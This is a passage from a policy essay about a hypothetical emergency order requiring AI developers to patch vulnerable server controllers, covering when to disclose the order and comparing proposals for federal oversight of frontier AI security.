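Anyone who reads an order learns where the weakness is. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline in October 2026 after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If the office published clause 3 on the first day, other hackers would start looking for the controller flaw three weeks before the manufacturer had a fix.

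The office could publish the clauses on appeal and expiry immediately, with a short statement that a security order to AI developers exists. It would hold back the technical clauses and the part of the finding that names the controllers until the fix had been available for a week. The measures in clause 4 would reveal little if they leaked, because they are useful against almost any thief.

Hundreds of engineers would carry out the order, so the office should expect the details to leak within weeks. Hackers already inside would also notice when their access stopped working. Secrecy mainly delays other attackers, so the most important measure is due on the first day, before they learn the details.

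The harder problem is that banks and hospitals may use the same servers and, while the order is secret, won't know to disconnect their controllers. CISA could privately warn the largest operators and direct federal agencies to act, but every new recipient makes a leak more likely. If the hackers were already attacking such organisations, the office should publish the instructions immediately, as CISA did after the SolarWinds attack, because secrecy would then help the attackers more than their victims.

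### Three proposals for stronger federal oversight

In the draft, the same office declares the emergency, chooses the measures, judges the alternatives and directs the audit. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes a similar concentration of power in the June 2026 executive order, which lets the NSA's director set the standard for dangerous models and decide which ones meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

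These centres could carry out the audit and drill in the draft, and might notice if the office had ordered the wrong measure. Liu accepts that adding an assessor takes time, so the office should not delay day 1 to bring one in. The centres also depend on government agencies for funding, which could make them slow to criticize the office. Liu also proposes published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. These criteria could be adapted to decide which company staff attend a classified briefing.

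OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's summary, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would build a federal framework on state laws, strengthen CAISI and prepare the rest of government for AI risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls the first part "reverse federalism" because it would turn laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. None of those laws clearly lets an official order better security in an emergency, so copying them would leave the same gap. But a stronger CAISI could supply the engineers the office needs to answer a request within 48 hours.

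OpenAI's later paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is closer to the draft. It calls for governments to require developers, companies that host models, and even users to "secure the systems they control". That would cover the cloud company as well as the four developers. Such a standing duty would also help the office justify the order in court, since the order would only specify what the duty required after the threat changed.

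*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026, no named author) proposes the most extensive inspection. It would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who already knew the clusters could tell the office on the first day which servers had the vulnerable controllers, and could watch the company disconnect them. But examiners with that much access would be valuable targets for foreign spies, so the limits on access to weights should apply to them too.

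The framework also calls for a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. This would give the office a list of measures before an emergency. However, the scale would rank models by how dangerous they are, and in this scenario attackers have found a new way in while the models have stayed the same. The office would still need the power to demand more protection for a model whose hazard level had not changed.
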